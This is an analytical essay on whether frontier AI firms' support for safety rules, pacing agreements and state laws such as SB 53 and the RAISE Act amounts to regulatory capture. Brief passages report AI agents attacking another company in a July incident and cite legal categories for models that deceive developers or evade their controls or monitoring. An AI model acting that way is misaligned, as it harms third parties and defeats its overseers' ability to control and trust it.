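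Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access to its offices and systems, much like an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, as an example of an evaluator, and compared the arrangement to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this step at once and asked governments to require it of the other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

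Amodei thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful systems go wrong, whereas researchers can learn a great deal from current models. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent the time on alignment.

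Amodei's essay bears on the capture charge because it said coordinated pacing would give developers this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A reader who shares his fears will take this as the ordinary case for a rule that binds everyone, while a sceptic will ask which company was ahead when he wrote it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, had just had two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf accepted that the concern was genuine and that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but he objected to letting the industry police itself.

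Altman endorsed the essay the same weekend and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. He wrote that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". He asked for Washington's help with international coordination, while Amodei also wanted its help with coordination among American companies. Elon Musk agreed with the call to slow down, although a year earlier he had cheered Sacks on against one of Anthropic's defenders. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as supporters.

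The support of Anthropic's rivals is only modest evidence that the essay's motive was safety. They had little reason to welcome it if it was a plan to lock in Anthropic's lead, but a slower race would also save every company involved a lot of money. The opponents had interests too. Jensen Huang called the risks overblown, and his company, Nvidia, which designs most advanced AI chips, would sell fewer of them if the build-out slowed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also played down the danger.

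### Trump, Vance and Ferguson

President Trump dismissed fears of human extinction on Thursday 10 September, before the essay appeared. On Sunday, at his golf resort in Ireland, he conceded that "we can put guardrails" but blamed "negative forces" for raising things that would not happen. On Monday he wrote in social media posts that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), and compared it to climate change, which he also calls a hoax. He said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that a conspiracy against AI and data centres pleased nobody but China. The same day he phoned Huang, who was speaking at a conference and put him on speaker. The two agreed that people were too alarmed.

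Trump's posts also claimed that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which is hard to reconcile with the word "hoax". White House officials believed at least some of the danger was real. In June they had used export-control law to block two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks, because they feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards.

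In another post, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, "if strongly implemented", would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He was criticizing the AI chiefs' business sense. Philip Morris is only a partial precedent, because it expected to survive regulation and gain on its competitors. If Trump was right that the AI companies were asking for regulation that would ruin them, they were either foolish or sincere, and either way they were not seeking protection from competition.

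Vice President Vance was milder. He told reporters on the same Monday that Americans should not be scared of anything, but that the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it smartly while competing with China. Boak (2026), in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, quotes him as feeling "a little bit weird" that so many frontier companies were "begging the government to regulate them". It felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Vance had voiced this suspicion about incumbents with an advantage in the Senate in 2024 and in Paris in 2025, and he now extended it to most of the leading developers. Once again, he did not say which rule would help which company.

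Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law along with the Justice Department, made a more specific argument on Tuesday 15 September. According to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he said that if companies were asking for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at once, "all of my alarm bells go off". He said they wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that everyone should be deeply suspicious. He was giving a personal opinion, noted that Trump would set AI policy, and did not name Anthropic. People often summarise his argument as saying that the companies want a regulatory moat, a fair paraphrase, though he did not use the word "moat" in these remarks. The word appeared in October in the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption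 Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The administration was in effect opposing the proposals on two grounds that weakened each other. Trump's argument and Ferguson's cannot both be true of the same rules and the same companies, because a rule that bankrupts the leading developers does not protect them from challengers. Each could be true of a different kind of rule. A strict limit on how fast companies may improve their models might ruin firms that have borrowed and spent in expectation of rapid growth, while a requirement for regular audits might cost them little but badly hurt a start-up. Trump's phrase "if strongly implemented" allows this reading, but neither man drew the distinction, which makes a large difference to whether it is reasonable to suspect capture.

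On 13 September Sacks wrote on X that if the unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, he supported the companies' decision to be responsible, but they should stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. He called the proposal regulatory capture and added a motive that he had not raised in 2025. He argued that a company whose product enabled a serious cyberattack would face "massive product-liability exposure", so its wish to slow down was not purely altruistic. That is probably true, but it is an odd complaint. Liability exists to make companies careful, so a company that slows down because it might have to pay for damage is responding as the law intends. It would be different if the company wanted a statute to limit its liability. In a column agreeing with Sacks, Erickson noted that Amodei's essay did not mention liability.

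### Would a joint slowdown be a cartel?

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge many other kinds of cooperation, including most joint work on technical standards, by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement to delay better products looks like a limit on output, which cartels usually impose.

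In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Court held that a belief that competition is dangerous cannot justify an agreement to suppress it, and that only Congress could make such an exception. Amodei therefore had reason to think the most ambitious part of his second step needed the government's help.

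Sacks had a harsher interpretation. Erickson's column quotes him as writing that the companies should "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel", and that METR was not independent because it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The column also quotes Amodei as writing that "for antitrust reasons" it would help if the government mediated the companies' discussions or at least enabled them, and presents this as the best evidence for Sacks's view. These quotations deserve some caution because Erickson says Claude wrote nearly all of the column. On the left, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse but thought safety talks could go ahead if properly structured.

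Ferguson's point about the combination of requests is economically sound. Cartels tend to collapse because newcomers undercut them or members cheat. Regulation can keep newcomers out, and an exemption lets members agree openly. Amodei's embedded evaluators would help detect cheating. He describes them as the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and Stigler argued in 1964 that collusion depends on whether members can catch one another breaking the agreement. But an honest safety pact needs the same things, because it also fails if an outsider races ahead or a member cheats in secret. Monitoring and broad membership therefore don't distinguish a safety pact from a cartel. Better clues would be whether the agreement limits only the release of models that fail a safety test or also prices and customers, who decides when a limit ends, and whether a small company that passes the same tests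 can go as fast as it likes. Amodei's essay was too preliminary to settle most of these questions.

It was also doubtful that the companies could form a cartel. Semafor's Liz Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, argued that technology executives compete too fiercely and that Meta's Zuckerberg did not want to join one. An agreement that left Meta out would give it time to catch up. Her argument eases concern about a private pact more than about Amodei's request that governments require every frontier company to accept evaluators, because Meta could not refuse such a requirement.

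The companies' defenders said that much of the work needed no exemption. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, an article by the lawyer Miller, argued that the law already gave developers several ways to cooperate on safety, with different degrees of protection and oversight. Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. Sacks had made nearly the same point, saying that nobody needed permission, at least to slow down alone.

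By 20 September, eight days after the essay, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company under the Sherman Act, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. The lawsuit showed why a company might want permission to coordinate, although Sacks had dismissed the legal risk as a pretence. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relied on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and several chief executives saying similar things in public may not amount to one.

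Enforcers did not reach a common view that autumn. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a top US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. The official sounded much more open than Ferguson had. Law360 also reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. On 17 November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether existing law was enough to distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion.

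### The White House accord of 29 September

Two weeks after the "HOAX" post, Trump invited many of the same executives to lunch. Amodei, Musk, Huang, Zuckerberg, Nadella, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, attended. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, report that Trump afterward praised "tremendous self-policing" and announced that he and the companies' leaders had signed a voluntary accord. It is officially called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence.

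The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits for their most advanced models, which appear to be each company's own controls, an internal audit, an external audit and board oversight. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) counts six companies. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories, and lists Anthropic and Nvidia among the companies at the meeting.

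*Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord creates no binding rules, and *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) reports that it leaves room for later legislation. The accord sets no legal penalty for a company that breaks its word, though the company would risk embarrassment, and perhaps an FTC case if the broken promise had deceived consumers. Trump said that the Justice Department and the FBI already supplied regulation "automatically". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, Axios, 2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

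The accord went some way toward the first step of Amodei's plan but did little about the second. An external auditor does a similar job to an embedded evaluator, but may learn much less from visits than an evaluator who works inside the company. The reported terms cover how companies check their models, not how fast they build them, and on the day of the signing Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. On the third step, the United States and China had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump played this down too, asking why he would want to do anything when America was leading. OpenAI was already slowing down on its own. It had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the lunch, and Altman told CNBC that pacing sometimes meant not training a model at all.

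The accord is a voluntary promise by large companies, so it puts no burden on start-ups and creates no barrier to entry. But Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding. If it did, small developers would have to pay for audits on terms that their largest competitors had negotiated with the president. Ferguson's suspicion would then apply to a White House policy at least as well as to Amodei's essay.

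### October and after

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, rejected the accord on 4 October. "Self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure," she said in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), and she called on Congress to act. Khan objected that the companies had escaped regulation, while Republicans had mostly objected that the companies wanted it. That month Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican from Ohio, wrote to Amodei to complain. By 24 October Axios had summarised the mood in a headline, "Washington's message to AI execs: Please shut up". Neither the letter nor the headline was a punishment, but a company that needs votes in Congress or federal contracts has reasons to care about both.

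Garekar reports that congressional leaders agreed that something should be done but had no firm plan. Proposals ranged from rules on catastrophic biological and nuclear risks to a ban on superintelligent AI. According to Erickson's column, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level agency for AI within days of an Anthropic researcher's public resignation on 8 September. Sanders has no obvious wish to protect Anthropic from competition, so his support makes the proposals look less like a favour to the company, though Yandle would say that a "bootlegger", a business that stands to profit from regulation, always hopes for such allies. Rahm Emanuel, a Democrat and former congressman, used the essay against Trump, calling it an admission that the country was driving on a dark, wet road "with the headlights off". With the midterm elections approaching and voters worried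 about jobs and data centres, both parties had reasons to talk about AI that had little to do with the merits of Amodei's plan.

Amodei (2026) maintained his request in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He praised the White House for the channel with China and credited the accord with advocating steps on evaluators similar to Anthropic's own. He then asked for legislation that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set "speed limits" to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely, and would govern the pace of frontier development more generally. He still considered a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He said Anthropic had begun to follow parts of the framework voluntarily.

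Replacing an agreement with a law answers part of the cartel charge. If Congress sets a speed limit, companies do not have to agree on one among themselves or get an antitrust exemption to obey it. Ferguson's other objection still applies, because a law can shut out newcomers more thoroughly than any private agreement. Whether this law would do so depends on which companies it covers and how much it costs them to comply.

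## Do the rules these companies support favour them over rivals?

Three state bills are specific enough to show which companies a safety law would burden, and how heavily. California's SB 1047 passed the legislature in August 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, has applied in California since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which closely resembles SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three identify the most advanced models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, with a threshold of 10²⁶. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, when nobody can yet know how dangerous the finished model will be.

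### Coverage, duties and penalties

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (final version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs; also large fine-tuned versions of such models | Over 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the full duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Developers with revenue of about $500 million or more in the previous year |
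| Main duties | Safety protocol, ability to shut the model down, yearly outside audit, no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments, report on risks from internal use | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
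| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Smaller frontier developers | No lighter category | Basic report on each new model, incident reports | Lighter duties, including a transparency report |

The vetoed bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), was by far the most demanding. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. A start-up could hardly have come under the bill by accident, because it would have had to spend more than $100 million on training a model, or more than $10 million on fine-tuning (further training) one that already qualified.

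SB 53 does not forbid anyone to release a model. A draft that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed in mid-2025 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement. The enacted text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *California SB 53* (2025), imposes especially light requirements on frontier developers below the revenue line. For each new model they must publish their website, a way to contact them, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. An employee could probably write that report in an afternoon. They must also report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but the clause on civil penalties names only large developers.

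New York ended up with much the same rules as California. As first signed, the RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models, according to JD Supra. It also covered models that cost more than $5 million to make by distillation (training a small model on the output of a larger one), and it exempted universities doing academic research. A later amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

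This change helped newcomers. A start-up that has raised a billion dollars and spent most of it on computing, but has almost no sales, would have faced the full duties under the first version but faces only the lighter ones under the second. A company that wanted to keep such rivals out would have preferred the first version's spending test.

### A fixed cost on companies of different sizes

Suppose, as an illustration, that full compliance costs every company $5 million a year for lawyers, testers and record-keeping. A developer with $33 billion in revenue would spend about 0.015 percent of it on compliance. A developer with just over $500 million would spend about 1 percent, roughly 66 times as large a share. A company that trains no model using more than 10²⁶ operations would spend nothing, and a company that trains such a model but earns less than $500 million would have only the cheap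 duties.

Salop and Scheffman's formula gives the same result more exactly. If the law exempts the small rivals, their costs do not rise, so the price does not change and the dominant firm loses the $5 million. The cost also does not drive small firms out of the market, since they don't pay it.

Companies that have just passed the revenue threshold therefore have the most reason to complain. A developer with revenue of $500 million and a profit margin of 10 percent earns $50 million, and would spend a tenth of that on compliance. Few would turn down sales to stay below the threshold, since the duties begin only in the following year and compliance would soon be a small expense for a company growing that fast. California also counts the revenue of affiliates, which are companies under common control. A small laboratory would therefore take on the full duties if a technology giant bought it,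 but not if the giant held only a minority stake without control.

SB 53's fines also weigh more heavily on the smaller companies it covers. The maximum of $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.003 percent for the one earning $33 billion. SB 1047 would have treated companies more evenly, because its maximum penalty rose with the cost of the computing used to train the model. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, a first violation could have brought a fine of up to $100 million and a later one up to $300 million, but only if the violation caused harm or put public safety at imminent risk.

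The cost of complying with SB 53 is uncertain, but for companies already at the frontier it is probably well below the cost of their existing safety work. According to the law's findings, major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. A developer can also meet the duty to publish a transparency report by including the required information in a system card, the technical report that usually accompanies a new model. A newcomer that had never tested whether a model could help someone make biological weapons would have much more new work to pay for. The EU's AI Act offers only a rough comparison, because its rules for high-risk products cover different work. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies estimated in 2021 that a company without a quality-management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

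Both sides of the argument can cite the low cost of compliance for incumbents. It makes the law less likely to harm anyone, but it also fits Salop and Scheffman's description of a standard that is virtually costless to the firm that wants it. Anthropic was already doing most of what SB 53 requires when it endorsed the bill. A developer that reaches $500 million in revenue without a safety programme has to build one, and Anthropic gains a slight competitive advantage if that developer has to hire safety staff instead of more engineers. This advantage is over a handful of fast-growing companies, a much smaller group than the "startup ecosystem" that Sacks said state laws were damaging.

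There is little evidence so far on whether SB 53 or New York's law harms start-ups. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. Because SB 53's heavier duties apply to so few companies, a change in the number of new AI firms would reflect investors' mood more than the law's effects.

The RAISE Act places no duties on companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A developer could pass its own costs on to these companies, but the $5 million in the illustration comes to about $17 each when spread over the 300,000 business customers that Anthropic had in October 2025. Delay could cost customers much more if a law held back a model they were planning to use, but neither SB 53 nor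 the RAISE Act requires a developer to wait for official approval.

### Open-weight developers

SB 1047 would have been harder on developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change, than on companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which mostly run their models on servers they control. The bill's duty of reasonable care extended to a model's derivatives, including unmodified copies and some versions that other people had fine-tuned. The developer's tests also had to consider what would happen if someone removed the safeguards. Once people had downloaded Llama, Meta could not watch for misuse or withdraw the model, as OpenAI can with its own. Meta might still have faced a lawsuit over what those people did with it.

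Some of the bill's provisions reduced this disadvantage. Developers had to be able to shut down only the copies of a model that they controlled, not copies that others had downloaded. A company that fine-tuned a model enough became the developer responsible for the new version. The board that would have approved changes to the thresholds had a seat for the open-source community as well as one for industry. But lawyers could still have advised an open-weight developer against publishing a model that cost over $100 million, and closed rivals would have gained if the developer followed that advice.

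This is the best evidence in the texts of a rule that would have favoured some developers over others, but it does not establish capture. The bill would have exposed open-weight developers to liability because they cannot take a model back after release, which is also a reason to think their most capable models are more dangerous. Critics would have to show that the bill burdened these developers more than the extra danger justified. Regulatory capture also usually favours large incumbents over smaller rivals, whereas the open-weight developer with the most to lose in 2024 was Meta, a far bigger company than Anthropic.

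SB 53 largely removes the difference, because it has no rule on derivatives and no shutdown requirement. A developer's framework must describe how it protects weights from theft, but only "unreleased" ones, so the developer is free to publish weights when it chooses. The law also appears not to cover a start-up that adapts an open model, because it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. Developers whose users run the model privately are still at a disadvantage, because they will usually learn of an incident later than a developer that runs its model on its own servers. However, the 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident.

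### How customers can move business to large suppliers

Exempting small companies from a law does not always protect them from its effects, because their customers may respond to the law by choosing bigger suppliers. This happened in Europe after the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracked the technology vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors for EU residents fell by 15 percent. The websites were more likely to keep the top vendors than the others, so market concentration, a measure of how unevenly vendors share the business, rose by 17 percent.

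Johnson and colleagues found that the increase came mostly from vendors that use personal data, and from gains in the relative shares of Facebook's and Google's vendors. Websites' requests for consent did not explain it. By the end of 2018 the increase had disappeared overall but persisted among advertising vendors, the group that regulators scrutinised most.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) found more damage among smaller businesses. It examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the entry of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the regulation took effect.

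The app study is a poor guide to SB 53, because the GDPR applied to app makers of every size and SB 53 exempts almost all of them. The result on websites and vendors is harder to dismiss, because a website worried about breaking the privacy law had a reason to prefer a vendor with a large legal department, whatever the law required of small vendors. A bank or hospital choosing an AI supplier might likewise come to expect the published framework and risk summaries that SB 53 requires of large developers. A start-up without these documents would then have to produce them at its own expense or lose the contract, even though the law exempts it.

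The effect may be weaker in AI. Websites could be liable under the GDPR for how they shared data with vendors, whereas a hospital does not violate SB 53 by buying from an exempt company. Large customers also asked suppliers for security documents long before any AI law. Even so, customers' demands are a more plausible route from a transparency law to market concentration than the direct cost of compliance. Researchers could test this by comparing what AI customers demanded of small suppliers before and after January 2026.

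### Lower thresholds and blocked releases

Small companies could lose their exemptions if the thresholds or definitions change. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to reset its computing thresholds by the start of 2027 and every year after that, but the agency could not have changed the $100 million and $10 million cost tests. SB 53 gives officials less power. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year and recommends changes to the legislature, which would have to pass another law. In New York, the RAISE Act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Rulemaking can add duties faster than a new statute, though regulators generally cannot rewrite definitions set in statute.

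In October 2026, the press obtained a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and shown to lawmakers. It would set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the state figure. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the response Sacks posted on X the next day. He said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

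Sacks was more specific here than in 2025, and the arithmetic partly supports him. SB 1047 paired its threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a cost of $100 million. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations cost $10 million, which many venture-funded start-ups could afford. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross any fixed threshold. But Anthropic has described the lower threshold as one for large developers. If the bill defines "large" by revenue, as California and New York do, a start-up that spends $10 million on training would be exempt from the main duties until its revenue reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Sacks's prediction would come true only if the bill had no revenue test, or if Congress later removed it.

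The draft also goes beyond transparency by letting the government block risky models. In June 2026 Anthropic had already called for governments to have this power (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes how this would work. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damages, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. If they found an imminent risk of one of these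 kinds, they would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to tell the department.

A power to block releases is less of a barrier to entry than the licensing that Altman proposed in 2023. A licence delays even a harmless model, whereas under the draft a company may release its model unless the government intervenes. Suppose a start-up spends $20 million a month and a licence takes six months. The wait costs it $120 million, 24 times the compliance bill in the earlier illustration, while an established company can keep selling its older models. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argued that Anthropic needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly". A licence could help preserve an oligopoly in a way that a law exempting newcomers could not, at least directly.

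The draft could still disadvantage particular competitors. A closed developer that fails an evaluation can tighten the safeguards on its servers and try again. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, however, so its developer may have to make the model less capable to pass. Evaluations also add a fixed cost for every company the bill covers. If only a few organisations can do them, developers that already work with those organisations will find it easier to book an evaluation.

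Safety advocates attacked the same draft for the opposite reason. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model. He concluded that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. The draft would also preempt some state AI laws. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, Sacks alleged ordinary capture and Hashim alleged corrosive capture.

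Both criticisms could be partly right, since a bill can be lenient with the largest developers and still cost mid-sized ones more than it should. But answering them would require opposite amendments. Raising the threshold to satisfy Sacks would leave more models unexamined, while giving the government wider grounds to block a release, as Hashim's argument implies, would make the bill more like a licensing system.

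### Claude models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which changes how far the state laws reach. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the statement to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, whose *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) gives figures on how its models had improved. The opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes the statement that many of the models used "considerably less", and adds that Anthropic has said the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the initial training.

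A model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations is not a "frontier model" in California or New York, however capable it is. Its developer does not have to publish a transparency report for it, and California encourages but does not require reports of incidents that involve it. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the line, and the word "most" suggests it has. Its safety framework must then cover that model but need not cover those below the line. A company whose models all stay below the line is not a frontier developer, even if it earns $33 billion, because the revenue test applies only to companies that meet the computing test.

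Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models below SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations weakens the claim that these laws protect incumbents. If a company can train a leading model below that threshold, a start-up can challenge the leaders without meeting any of the law's requirements. But the disclosure also gives critics a new argument. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If so, the law Anthropic endorsed may cover a rival's model but not an equally capable Claude model.

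Anthropic's later proposal would reduce any such advantage. McCandlish said that the company had described a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and had recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because it would cover more Claude models, but conceded that the company could not see its competitors' training data. He also said that the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face incident in July, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company, outside the rules. SB 53 might not have covered much of the incident even with a lower threshold, because most of its categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the damage was small. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way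 that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Lowering the threshold would solve the problem only for a while. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter replying to the LessWrong post, guessed that training methods that became available in 2026 give about three times as much capability for the same amount of computing. If developers made an improvement of that size every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. A threshold of 10²⁵ would then miss models as capable as those today's threshold misses. Cheaper computing would also let a growing number of ordinary companies exceed the threshold. Sacks's complaint that a fixed number will cover too many companies and McCandlish's that it misses powerful models can therefore both be correct.

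The obvious alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. Kaplan considers one measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model has learned to predict text before developers train it for particular tasks. It helps forecast a model's strength but takes no account of the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, and Kaplan lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. An early version of SB 1047, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and models trained with less computing that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well. That would have covered an efficient Claude model, but it would also have left small developers unsure whether the law applied to them and covered some that had spent little money. Legislators could spare small companies by combining a capability test with the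 $500 million revenue test, but a dangerous model from a small company would then escape the main duties. California's legislators foresaw this gap in SB 53, writing that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need another law.

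## What does the companies' lobbying record show about their motives?

The state laws give established developers at most a slight advantage, but this doesn't settle the question of motive, since a company can support a fair law for selfish reasons or believe in good faith in a law that favours it. Its lobbying is better evidence than the text of a bill. A company seeking an advantage is likely to favour rules that are cheap for it to follow and expensive for its rivals, ask in private for changes that lighten its own duties, and shift its position when the market or the party in power changes. A company that fears the technology is likely to accept duties it does not already meet, ask for the same things in private as in public, and keep asking even when this loses it money or allies. If it changes its position, it is likely to do so in response to new evidence about AI.

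Much of what companies do fits both motives. A sincere company wants rules it can follow, and a calculating one may accept some burden for the sake of its reputation. A company may also want protection from the government. In June 2026, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Politico report that executives at frontier companies thought the Trump administration's improvised controls on models did more damage than anything Biden had proposed. They now wanted a formal framework, although the industry had donated heavily to Trump in the hope of being left alone. A company in that position would want to know what officials may do to it even if it had no competitors.

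### Anthropic's letters on SB 1047

In July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the California legislature, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. Above all, it wanted the state to move from "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" to deterrence, penalising developers whose carelessness led to a catastrophe rather than telling them which precautions to take.

Legislators made some of the requested changes. The amended bill dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have issued detailed guidance, and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred. It gave some of the office's powers to the Government Operations Agency, which could set binding requirements for private auditors, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the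 bill, said the changes addressed the main concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry, so Anthropic was not solely responsible for them.

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill now gave companies real incentives to think about foreseeable risks, because courts would consider their safety protocols when assessing liability. It still disliked the remaining powers over audits. XM's *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs* quotes Amodei as saying that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but that "we are not certain of this". Anthropic's main rivals did not endorse the bill. Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, and OpenAI said that regulation was a job for the federal government.

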